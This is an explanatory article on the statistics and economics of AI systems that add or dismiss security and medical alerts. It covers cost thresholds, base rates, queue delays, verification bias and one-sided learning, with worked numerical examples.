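# The asymmetric danger of AI systems that dismiss alerts rather than raise them

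## What it means for an AI to add a finding or dismiss one

Hospitals, banks and corporate security teams search large numbers of ordinary cases for the few that matter, such as a tumor among healthy scans, a stolen card among normal payments, or an intruder among routine logins. Detection software or a person raises an alert when a case may need attention, and staff then check it. Most alerts are harmless, and many teams receive more than they can read.

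An AI system that sits between the detector and the staff can add alerts or dismiss them. An adding AI looks for cases that everyone else has overlooked and raises new alerts for people to review. A dismissing AI works on existing alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless, so that nobody has to read them. When an adding AI raises a false alarm, somebody spends time on it and finds out that it was false. When a dismissing AI closes a real case, no routine record shows the error unless the harm surfaces later by some other route. The worry about dismissing AI is mostly about these errors, called silent misses.

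Microsoft Defender includes both kinds of agent. According to Microsoft, its Dynamic Threat Detection Agent runs in the background, looks for threats that rule-based detection missed, and adds each new alert to the ordinary queue. Its Security Alert Triage Agent starts work whenever a supported alert appears. According to Microsoft's documentation, it resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms, but if it classifies an alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. This can save analysts a lot of reading, since Microsoft reports that in most organizations more than 90% of the emails employees flag as suspicious are false positives, which the agent resolves on its own.

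### The range of powers

Few AI systems only add findings or only dismiss them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers ask whether to automate each function and to what extent. Designers can grade an AI's power over an alert queue in the same way.

An AI has the least power when it only marks findings for a human reader. For example, some software outlines a suspected fracture on an X-ray without changing the case's place in the queue. In a 2025 order, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, defined a class of such products that aid in the "detection, localization, and characterization" of disease on medical images, according to Carey in *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*.

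Reordering the reading queue goes a step further. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) describes how radiologists, who would otherwise read non-emergency images in order of arrival, first read those that triage software labels positive. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) limits the software's power by defining it as a device that "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The rule still lists the risk that notifications about some patients may delay the reading of other patients' images.

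In a radiology department that reads everything, deprioritizing a case, or moving it down the queue, risks delaying it. The risk is worse for a team that never finishes its queue. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report from Microsoft's internal measurements that organizations see up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. Under those conditions, deprioritizing a case can amount to dismissing it, even if nobody decided to do so.

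An AI may also recommend closing an alert and leave the decision to a person. Freitas and Gharib mention Copilot Guided Response, an older Microsoft system that suggests verdicts on incidents to analysts. The analyst formally dismisses the alert, but how much of the judgment is the analyst's depends on how closely they look before agreeing.

The next way to dismiss an alert is to close it with a log entry, as the Security Alert Triage Agent does. It tags the incident and records its verdict, with the reasons and evidence behind it. An analyst who disagrees can change the classification, but the workflow doesn't require anyone to review the record.

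In the most extreme form of dismissal, the case disappears from view. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects individual computers, lets staff write rules that either resolve or hide alerts they know are harmless. Microsoft explains that resolved alerts stay in a section of the queue where people can find them, while hidden ones don't appear on the dashboard, on the device's page or in the data feed to other programs. People write these rules, but anyone who builds an AI that dismisses alerts must also choose whether to resolve or hide them. The medical equivalent of hiding an alert is the rule-out device, software that removes scans it classifies as disease-free from the radiologist's reading list. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them FDA researchers, examined such devices for breast screening in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out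 Devices* (2023).

The important distinction is between reordering alerts and closing them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of security tools by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), formally defines a prioritization model as one that assigns each alert a number, which determines its order, and a filter as one that marks each alert as pass or suppress. Staff time limits how far down a ranked list analysts can read, so an extra analyst gets more of the list read but makes no difference to alerts that a filter has suppressed.

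### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Suppose a security team gets 10,000 alerts a week, 50 of them real. It installs an AI that dismisses alerts, and the AI closes 6,000, including five of the real ones.

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the queue | 45 (true positives) | 3,955 (false positives) | 4,000 |
| Dismissed | 5 (false negatives) | 5,995 (true negatives) | 6,000 |
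| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the AI left the alert for people to see. The 3,955 false positives are false alarms that the original detector raised and the AI failed to dismiss.

The base rate, the share of all cases that are real, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. That is high for this field. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, about one of the team's 10,000 alerts would be real.

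The AI cut the team's workload by 60% that week, but it dismissed five real attacks. The error rate depends on the denominator. The false-negative rate divides the five missed attacks by all 50 real ones, which gives 10%. Its complement, 90%, is the AI's sensitivity, also called recall. The false omission rate divides the same five attacks by all 6,000 alerts the AI dismissed, which gives 0.083%. Its complement, 99.92%, is the negative predictive value, the share of dismissed alerts that were harmless.

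Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) use these definitions of the false-negative rate and the negative predictive value in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, a study of AI agents that triage security alerts. They insist on considering analysts' workload together with missed attacks, because a system that dismissed every alert would send analysts no work but miss every attack.

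A short formula connects the two error rates:

false omission rate = (false-negative rate × base rate) ÷ share of cases dismissed

In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.005 ÷ 0.60, which again gives 0.083%. Because the base rate is in the numerator, the false omission rate approaches zero as problems become rarer, regardless of how well the AI performs.

Intensive care differs in that genuine alarms are common. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested a system that retains, suppresses or defers alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. In their benchmark, 71% of the alarms are false. The system suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones, so roughly 0.8% of the suppressed alarms were genuine. It misses a far smaller share of real cases than the security team's AI (1.5% against 10%), but its false omission rate is about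 ten times as high. Someone who compared the two by negative predictive value alone would pick the security team's AI, which misses a larger share of real cases. Syed and Yasaei capped the false omission rate at 5% with 95% confidence, which makes good sense for a ward where nearly a third of alarms are genuine. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but they note that alarms from the same recording are not.

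### The same week with an adding AI

If the team instead installs an AI that adds alerts, the original 10,000 stay in the queue. The AI searches the events that triggered no alert and raises 300 more alerts, of which 5 are real.

The AI that adds alerts was wrong in 295 of 300 cases. But 1.7% of its alerts were real, compared with 0.5% in the team's existing queue, and it added 3% to the team's reading. More importantly, someone reviews and closes each of the 295 false alarms. By Friday the team knows how much work the AI added, and can raise the threshold or turn the AI off if it was too much. The AI that dismisses alerts made only 5 serious errors, but no one saw any of them.

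Like an AI that dismisses findings, an AI that adds them can miss attacks without the team noticing. Some of the events it searched and passed over may have been real attacks, and the team cannot calculate its false negative rate because nobody knows how many attacks there were.

Microsoft's evaluation of its adding agent shows that false alerts and missed activity are found in different ways. Over 120 days of ordinary use, Freitas and Gharib collected customer grades on 1,088 of the agent's alerts, and customers marked 217 as false. The count covers only the alerts that customers chose to grade. To find out what the agent missed, the researchers had to run an experiment. They chose ten complex incidents, deleted all the alerts from one phase of each attack, ran the agent on the remaining raw activity data, and had security experts compare its output with the deleted alerts. With the newer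 of two language models, the agent recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity and missed the rest. The researchers kept the sample small because expert review is expensive.

### The difference in baseline

A security team can tolerate an AI that adds findings but misses a third of what it looks for, because without the AI the team would have missed all of it. But when an AI that dismisses alerts closes a real case, the team loses something a detector had already found and was sending to a person.

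*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* distinguishes two rules in medical statistics for combining two tests. Under "believe the positive", a case counts as positive if either test is positive, whereas "believe the negative" requires both to be. An AI that adds findings follows the first rule, because the team hears of an event if either the old detector or the AI flags it. An AI that dismisses findings follows the second, because a real case leads to action only if the AI leaves it in the queue and the analyst then recognizes it.

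Believing the positive, which counts a case as positive if either test is positive, raises both sensitivity and the number of false positives. Believing the negative, which requires both tests to be positive, lowers both. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* shows that the combined sensitivity under this second rule cannot fall below the sum of the two tests' sensitivities minus one.

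In the security team example, suppose the analysts recognize 90% of the real alerts they read. With the full queue, they catch 45 of the 50. The AI also keeps 45 of the 50, so with it in place the analysts catch between 40 and 45. They still catch 45 if they would have misjudged all five of the real alerts the AI dismissed. If they would have recognized all five, they catch only 40, which is the minimum of 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 80%. If the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs, the expected number is 40.5. The number of wrongly dismissed alerts is thus an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage depends on how often the AI and the analysts misjudge the same alerts. As long as the analysts read exactly as they did before, an AI that dismisses alerts cannot get them above 45.

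Researchers usually test a rule-out device for breast screening by running it over archived scans and combining its output with the radiologists' original decisions. Fan and colleagues point out that in such a simulation sensitivity can only stay the same or fall, while specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, can only stay the same or rise. In one American study they reanalyzed, the device excluded 19.3% of cases. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. Because the study's design fixed the direction of both changes, only their sizes are findings.

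The baseline also determines how an AI can fail safely. When the language model inside Microsoft's alert-adding agent keeps returning malformed output, the agent drops the candidate alert, which leaves the customer no worse off than without the agent. An AI that dismisses alerts needs the opposite default and must keep the alert in the queue if anything goes wrong.

All of this holds only if people keep looking as they did before, which Fan and colleagues call an assumption. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Analysts with 4,000 alerts may read each one more carefully than analysts with 10,000, so dismissing alerts could increase the number of attacks they catch. An AI that adds findings does harm if people stop looking at whatever it doesn't flag.

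### Why the asymmetry needs testing

Writers on alert triage often assume that dismissing a real attack is worse than raising a false alarm. In their problem statement, Ndichu and colleagues write that a suppressed attack brings "unbounded organizational damage", while a false alarm "merely consumes analyst time". If the damage were literally unbounded, a security team could never dismiss an alert that had any chance of being real, and no team works that way. For American breast screening, Fan and colleagues use a finite ratio estimated from radiologists' own behavior, in which a correct decision about a patient with cancer is worth 162 times a correct decision about a healthy one.

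False alerts may do more than waste an analyst's time, because analysts need that time to catch attacks. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* compares two AI systems that point out possible growths to the doctor during the examination. With the system that gave fewer false alarms, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 50.4% of examinations, compared with 44.3% without AI. With the system that gave many, they found adenomas in 43.4%, no better than without AI. Too many alerts also cause misses, and an analyst who skims past a real attack late in a long shift leaves no more record of it than a dismissing AI does. The fair comparison for a dismissing AI is therefore with what tired analysts catch in the full queue, which is usually not everything.

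## When dismissing an alert is the right choice

Reviewing an alert costs money whether or not the alert is real. Dismissing it costs money only if it was real. Let c be the cost of one review, L the loss from one missed case, and p the probability that a particular alert is real, and suppose for the moment that a review always catches a real case. Reviewing the alert then costs c, and dismissing it costs p × L on average. Dismissal is cheaper whenever p × L is smaller than c, so the team should

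dismiss when p < c ÷ L

If a review takes $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $200,000, an alert is worth reviewing only if it has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. Dismissing an alert with a 1 in 50,000 chance has an expected loss of $4, less than the $20 cost of reviewing it. A team that reviewed a million such alerts would spend $20 million to prevent 20 attacks costing $4 million in total. It would do better to let those attacks through and spend the money on a defense that prevents more harm. So a team can be right to dismiss alerts even when it knows that some of them are real.

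Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a slightly different threshold, c ÷ (c + L), because they count the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With a $20 review and a $200,000 miss, the two thresholds are practically identical. The difference is larger when a miss costs less relative to a review. If a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, their threshold is 0.0909 instead of 0.1.

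Reviews also fail sometimes. If analysts recognize only 90% of the real alerts they read, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × p × L, and the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about p and L.

### Errors in the estimates

If a missed attack really costs $2 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. The alert with a 1 in 50,000 chance then has an expected loss of $40, and the team should have read it. An AI that underestimates p by a factor of ten causes the same mistake, because the decision depends only on p × L.

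Overestimating p does less damage than underestimating it. An overestimate wastes at most $20 per alert. If the AI puts an alert at 1 in 50,000 when the truth is 1 in 500, dismissing it costs $400 on average, and that loss rises with p. Even a small chance of a bad underestimate can make review the better choice. Suppose the AI's estimate of 1 in 50,000 is right for 95% of alerts of a certain kind, but the other 5% have a 1 in 500 chance of being real. The average chance is then about 1 in 8,400, which is high enough that the team should review them all unless it can tell the two groups apart.

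This is why Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrate their models, adjusting the scores so that about 1% of the alerts with a score of 1% are real. They also add a safety rule that escalates any alert the model is unsure about, which they define as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. But the system already escalates every alert above their cost-based cutoff of 0.0909, so the safety rule never changes a decision. The doubtful alerts that need protection are just below the cutoff.

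Many detectors produce a raw score instead of a probability. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give the best cutoff when the scores of harmless events and attacks follow two bell curves of equal width:

cutoff = midpoint of the two averages + (variance ÷ distance between the averages) × ln η

Here η is the cost of a false alarm times the share of harmless events, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of attacks. If 2% of events are attacks and a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, η is 1 and the cutoff is at the midpoint. The cutoff rises as attacks become rarer and falls as misses become more costly. Because of the variance term, a given error in cost or base rate moves the cutoff further when the two curves overlap more, so a weak detector needs better estimates than a strong one.

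The rule applies to each alert separately, so a team that judges an AI only by its totals can miss which dismissals were right. In the earlier example of a security team with 10,000 alerts a week, the AI closed 6,000, five of them real. Reviewing all 6,000 would have cost $120,000, and analysts who recognize 90% of real alerts would have prevented $900,000 in losses, so the AI closed too many. Closing the whole batch would have saved money only if a missed attack cost less than about $27,000. Still, most of the 6,000 may have been safe to close. For example, 5,000 might have had almost no chance of being real and the other 1,000 a chance of 1 in 200, which averages to 1 in 1,200 across the batch.

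### The base-rate problem

Detectors produce so many false alarms because attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a hypothetical office with a few dozen computers that log a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the harmless records, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

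To make two thirds of the alarms real, the detector's false-alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000. Its detection rate matters much less. At that false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms are still real if the detector catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them.

Axelsson thought that staff would stop caring about alarms long before 98% of them were false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he argued from studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. Researchers have since tested how false alarms affect trust in other settings. Under the cost rule, however, a false-alarm share of 98% is no reason to dismiss any alarms if the team has the time and patience to read them all. An alarm with a 2% chance of being real carries an expected loss of $4,000 at the prices above, which is 200 times the cost of reading it.

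Axelsson also described a "base-rate fallacy in reverse", the same effect that keeps a dismissing AI's false omission rate low when real cases are rare. In his example office, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

At larger scales, no team can read every alert. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise at the US Army Research Laboratory with a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day (a 2011 figure), or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a typical rate for published methods, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher counted individual packets, and he notes that detectors that examine whole sessions have less of a problem.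 But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, something has to discard most of those alarms before people see them.

### Alerts that nobody has time to read

If staff have time to review only some of their alerts, they dismiss the rest by neglect. Suppose the team with 10,000 alerts a week, 50 of them real, has time for 4,000. If analysts take the alerts in order of arrival, they read about 20 of the real ones and recognize 18. If the AI first closes 6,000 alerts, including five real ones, the analysts can read all of the remaining 4,000 and recognize 40 or 41. The AI more than doubles the number of attacks caught, although it could only reduce that number if the analysts had time to read every alert.

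However, few teams read alerts strictly in order of arrival. If existing severity labels already put 40 of the 50 real alerts in the first 4,000, the analysts recognize 36 without any AI, and the gain shrinks to four or five. If the labels put more than 45 there, the analysts recognize fewer real alerts with the AI than without it. So a team needs to know how well its current order works before it can tell whether the AI helps.

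Limited capacity also changes the threshold. When reading one alert means leaving another unread, the real cost of a review is the expected loss from the unread alert. If the 4,000th most suspicious alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, a place in the reading queue is worth $200. The team should leave every less likely alert unread, including many that it would read if it had more staff. It also has a good reason to hire, since each extra review costs $20 and prevents almost $200 in expected losses.

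This argument supports ranking alerts as much as closing them. If the AI moves the 6,000 alerts to the bottom of the queue, the analysts catch the same 40 or 41 attacks, and in a quiet week they can read the low-ranked alerts too. One advantage of closing is that the AI can record a reason for it, whereas nobody makes a decision about an alert that simply goes unread.

Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst makes a decision. This would be the right baseline for judging an AI that dismisses alerts, but independent measurements of it are hard to find. The researchers cite industry reports as evidence that backlogs are growing, and the figure that organizations never resolve 51% of their incidents comes from Microsoft, which sells triage software. A team can easily measure its own rate, but it should not count the AI's closures as investigations,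 because the AI could then lower the rate by closing more alerts. A low rate also doesn't prove that the staff can keep up, because the organization may be limiting the number of alerts. U.S. Bank once capped its money-laundering alerts to match the number of investigators it had.

### A simulation in which more review catches fewer attacks

Analysts dismiss real alerts too. In a simulation from September 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues modeled three detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events, with attacks making up 2% of all events. Their simulated analyst confirms 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the harmless ones. When the analyst had time for 12% of the alerts, the system detected 97.1% of attacks and acted wrongly on 12.6% of harmless events. Having the analyst review every alert cut false alarms to 0.7% but also reduced detection to 88.5%.

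The result depends on how the model treats an alert that nobody reviews. It assumes that the system acts on the alert automatically and stops the attack every time. With r as the share of alerts reviewed, the formula is

detection = 0.984 × [r × 0.90 + (1 − r) × 1]

The automatic response is assumed to stop every attack it acts on, while a review has a 90% chance of success, so more review can only lower detection. In an ordinary queue, an alert that nobody reads stops nothing. Changing the assumed success rate for unreviewed alerts from 100% to 0 reverses the finding. Detection then rises from 10.6% when the analyst reviews 12% of alerts to 88.5% when the analyst reviews them all. More generally, more review helps whenever the automatic response stops fewer than 90% of the attacks it acts on.

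Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that more human review would be better if automatic responses were unreliable. They chose which alerts to review at random, whereas a real team would start with the most suspicious ones, and they kept the analyst's accuracy the same however many alerts there were. The detectors are invented, and the model uses no data from a real security team.

The paper's formulas imply that, for any fixed set of costs, reviewing either all alerts or none is best, because detection and false alarms both change linearly with r, the share of alerts reviewed. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between. Out of 10,000 events, reviewing all alerts instead of 12% of them misses 17 more attacks and prevents about 1,170 wrong automatic actions. Leaving aside analysts' pay, full review is better unless one missed attack costs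 more than about 68 wrong actions, as it surely does for some companies.

The simulation gives little support to an AI that closes alerts, because its automation acts on unreviewed alerts and never closes any.

### Moving a case down the queue

A team can also wait before responding to an alert, instead of reviewing it now or dismissing it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem, that responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before a response. Radiology triage software similarly makes some scans wait by moving flagged ones ahead of them, and FDA researchers have calculated how long the unflagged scans then wait.

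Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, use standard results from queueing theory. Consider one radiologist who takes equally long over every type of scan, on average, and finishes the scan in hand before starting another. Scans arrive at random. Let ρ be the share of the radiologist's time that all scans take up, h the share that the high-priority scans take up, and w the average time a new arrival waits for the radiologist to finish the scan in hand. The average waits are:

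| Position in the queue | Average wait |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | w ÷ (1 − ρ) |
| High class | w ÷ (1 − h) |
| Low class | w ÷ [(1 − h) × (1 − ρ)] |

Dividing the last line by the first shows that a case in the low class waits 1 ÷ (1 − h) times as long as it would under first come, first served. While it waits, new high-priority scans go ahead of it and take up a share h of the radiologist's time, which leaves 1 − h for clearing the scans already ahead of it. A real case that the AI fails to flag waits as long as any other scan in the low class.

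*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* gives plausible numbers: 10-minute readings, a radiologist busy 80% of the time, disease in 10% of scans, and an AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. That AI flags 19.4% of scans, so h is about 0.16. Without it, everyone waits 40 minutes on average. With it, flagged patients wait about 9 minutes and unflagged patients about 47. The average wait for patients with the disease falls from 40 minutes to about 11. In return, most departments would accept about seven extra minutes of waiting for the one in twenty of these patients whom the AI misses.

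Missed cases wait longer as the AI flags more scans. If the high class takes up half the radiologist's time, a missed case waits twice as long. False alarms count toward h just as real cases do. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated brain scans with 30-minute readings and an AI that looks for blocked arteries. At the setting that saved patients with blocked arteries the most time, the AI delayed patients with a subdural hemorrhage, a bleed near the brain's surface that it doesn't look for, by less than about 15 minutes. When the AI flagged many more scans, the delay grew to about 50 minutes. These figures are for a radiologist who drops an ordinary scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, which makes the gains and the delays roughly a quarter larger than if the radiologist finishes the ordinary scan first.

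Adding a second AI, for subdural hemorrhage, solved the problem for those patients. But patients with another dangerous kind of bleeding, which no AI yet looked for, then waited considerably longer. An evaluation that covers only the diseases the software looks for would miss that delay.

Real departments seem to behave roughly as the models predict. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examines software that prioritizes scans for blood clots in the lungs. The researchers analyzed more than 11,000 cases and found that the software shortened reporting times in busy working hours but made little difference in quiet ones, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. When there is hardly any queue, moving a scan back does little harm, just as moving one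 to the front saves little time.

The formulas hold only while ρ is below 1, meaning that staff can keep up with the work. Once alerts arrive faster than staff can read them, high-priority alerts still move quickly, but waits for low-priority alerts grow without limit, so deprioritizing an alert amounts to dismissing it.

### The price of added findings

When an AI raises alerts, someone else has to review them. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, learned this in 2026. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happened to curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations that Stenberg leads. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, but it stopped on February 1 after a flood of AI-written reports, including one about a function that does not exist and a crash that never happened.

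The reports then resumed, and this time most of them were good, but that did not reduce the work. Each takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer because they are harder to rule out. Many describe ordinary bugs that pose no security risk, and people who run the same tools send duplicates. Stenberg lists 28 affected projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. A Linux Foundation survey, covered by Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that worthless AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

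In one of Stenberg's examples, from the security company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 (about $36 per finding), roughly 400 times the cost of the scan. If an unfixed flaw costs $200,000, then under the cost rule the company should still read any finding with more than about a 1 in 5,600 chance of being real. A volunteer who needs a full day for each report doesn't have the resources to do this, and will leave most of the findings unread even when the rule favors reading them.

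In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers no longer owe every report an answer. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks that finding possible flaws has become easy and that the bottleneck is now "assessing which ones are real". A maintainer who ignores a report can run a language model and probably find the same flaw again, so dismissing the report loses less information than it once did. But attackers can run the same models, so the flaw is as dangerous as ever.

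Another remedy is to dismiss most findings before they reach the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Dismissal makes sense here because no maintainer could have dealt with the raw list. However, we can't tell from the 99 reports how many real flaws were discarded.

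Even correct findings can do harm when people rush to act on them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The article cites Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security, who told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. That month, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others.

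The evidence that patching caused the outages is strong in only one case. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix from the summer and said that AI was not the cause. The government saw no sign of a link between the outages.

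The risk of acting on an added finding therefore counts toward c, which raises the threshold below which it is right to leave a flaw alone. The Straits Times reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. That is a minimum, since some attacks go undetected, but it suggests that many patches can wait for proper testing. Patches for dangerous flaws can wait only briefly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backward from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, so the chance of an attack can rise as soon as the patch is out.

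## Why a wrong dismissal leaves no record

The rule for dismissing alerts depends on p, the chance that an alert is real, and a team can correct a bad estimate of p only by finding out which alerts were real. Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password and signs in from abroad at 3 a.m. A detector raises an alert, but the AI puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 50,000 and closes the alert as ordinary travel.

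If the AI had left the alert in the queue, an analyst might have phoned the employee, learned that she was at home in bed, and recorded an attack. Because the AI dismissed it, nobody phones her, and the alert's only status in the database is the AI's own verdict. At the end of the month, the team counts the AI's errors by comparing its verdicts with the analysts', so it misses this one, which no analyst reviewed. When the developers retrain the AI, the alert is either missing from the training data or labeled as a harmless sign-in. If it is labeled harmless, the new version may give the intruder's next sign-in an even lower score.

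### Perfect scores from incomplete checks

Medical statisticians use the term "verification bias" for the distortion in the error count that arises when doctors check the true condition of only some patients, usually those who tested positive.

In the week when the security team received 10,000 alerts, 50 of them real, its AI closed 6,000, including five real ones. If we assume for now that analysts correctly judge every alert they read, they confirm 45 attacks among the remaining 4,000. The record then contains only those 45 real cases, all of which the AI left in the queue, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 100%, although the true figure is 90%. An AI that closed 40 of the 50 real alerts would get the same score, because the record would contain only the ten it left in the queue.

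Measured specificity, the share of harmless alerts that the AI dismisses, is by contrast too low. The AI escalated all 3,955 harmless alerts in the record, so the measured figure is zero, while the true figure is about 60%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medicine, where checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The measured share of escalated alerts that are real, 45 in 4,000, is accurate because analysts checked every escalated alert.

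Doctors often check a few negative results too, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

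But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales up the cancers found in each group to estimate the total for the whole group. The 50 cancers among the abnormal scans become about 67, and the five among the normal scans become 50. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

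### Counting misses from a sample

The same arithmetic works for alerts if the team checks some of its dismissals. Over a year, the AI in the example leaves 208,000 alerts in the queue, 2,340 of them real, and closes 312,000, of which 260 are real. The team doesn't know that last number. Its analysts review a random tenth of the closed alerts and find 26 attacks. Each of these stands for ten, so

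corrected sensitivity = 2,340 ÷ (2,340 + 26 ÷ 0.10) = 90%

The number of attacks the analysts find might vary by chance from about 16 to 36, which would put the estimate between 87% and 94%. That is accurate enough for most purposes.

The method is unreliable with only a single week's alerts. About 59% of the time, a random tenth of the 6,000 closed alerts contains none of the five missed attacks, and the corrected sensitivity is 100%. If the sample contains one of them, the estimate drops to 82%. No possible result is close to the true 90%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. In 2004, Dannecker and colleagues reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. They had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

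The correction still works if analysts make some mistakes. If they recognize only 90% of the real alerts they read in each group, the ratio stays the same. The ratio comes out too high if the real alerts that the AI closed are also harder for people to recognize.

Letting people choose what to check causes a more serious problem. The method assumes that only the AI's verdict affects an alert's chance of a review, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the results go wrong when doctors also refer patients for reasons other than the test result. Suppose the analysts pick the 31,200 closed alerts that look most suspicious to them and find 130 of the 260 missed attacks. Multiplying by ten gives 1,300 misses, five times the true number, and a sensitivity of 64%, which is too low. Checking the most suspicious alerts is still a good way to catch attacks.

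### Learning from one-sided feedback

Verification bias affects the evaluation of any AI, including one that never changes. If the AI also learns from its results, the missing outcomes influence its later decisions. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects cases one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts. The name refers to someone sorting apples who has to bite into each one to find out whether it is rotten. In alert triage, reviewing an alert corresponds to tasting the apple.

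In a longer paper, *Apple Tasting* (2000), they showed how to adapt ordinary learning methods to this situation. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in their own *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Take a method that learns the truth after every decision and makes at most M₊ unnecessary reviews and M₋ misses. With one-sided feedback, the adapted version makes, on average over T decisions, at most

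M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) mistakes

If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, the original method makes at most 14 mistakes, however long it runs. The adapted version makes at most 410 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and 4,010 in a million. The number of mistakes may keep growing, but their share of all decisions shrinks toward zero. The result assumes that some rule the learner could find classifies every case correctly. Raman and colleagues later proved a similar result for noisy data, where no rule is perfect.

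According to *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020), the adaptation explores by randomly turning some rejections into acceptances, less often as time passes.

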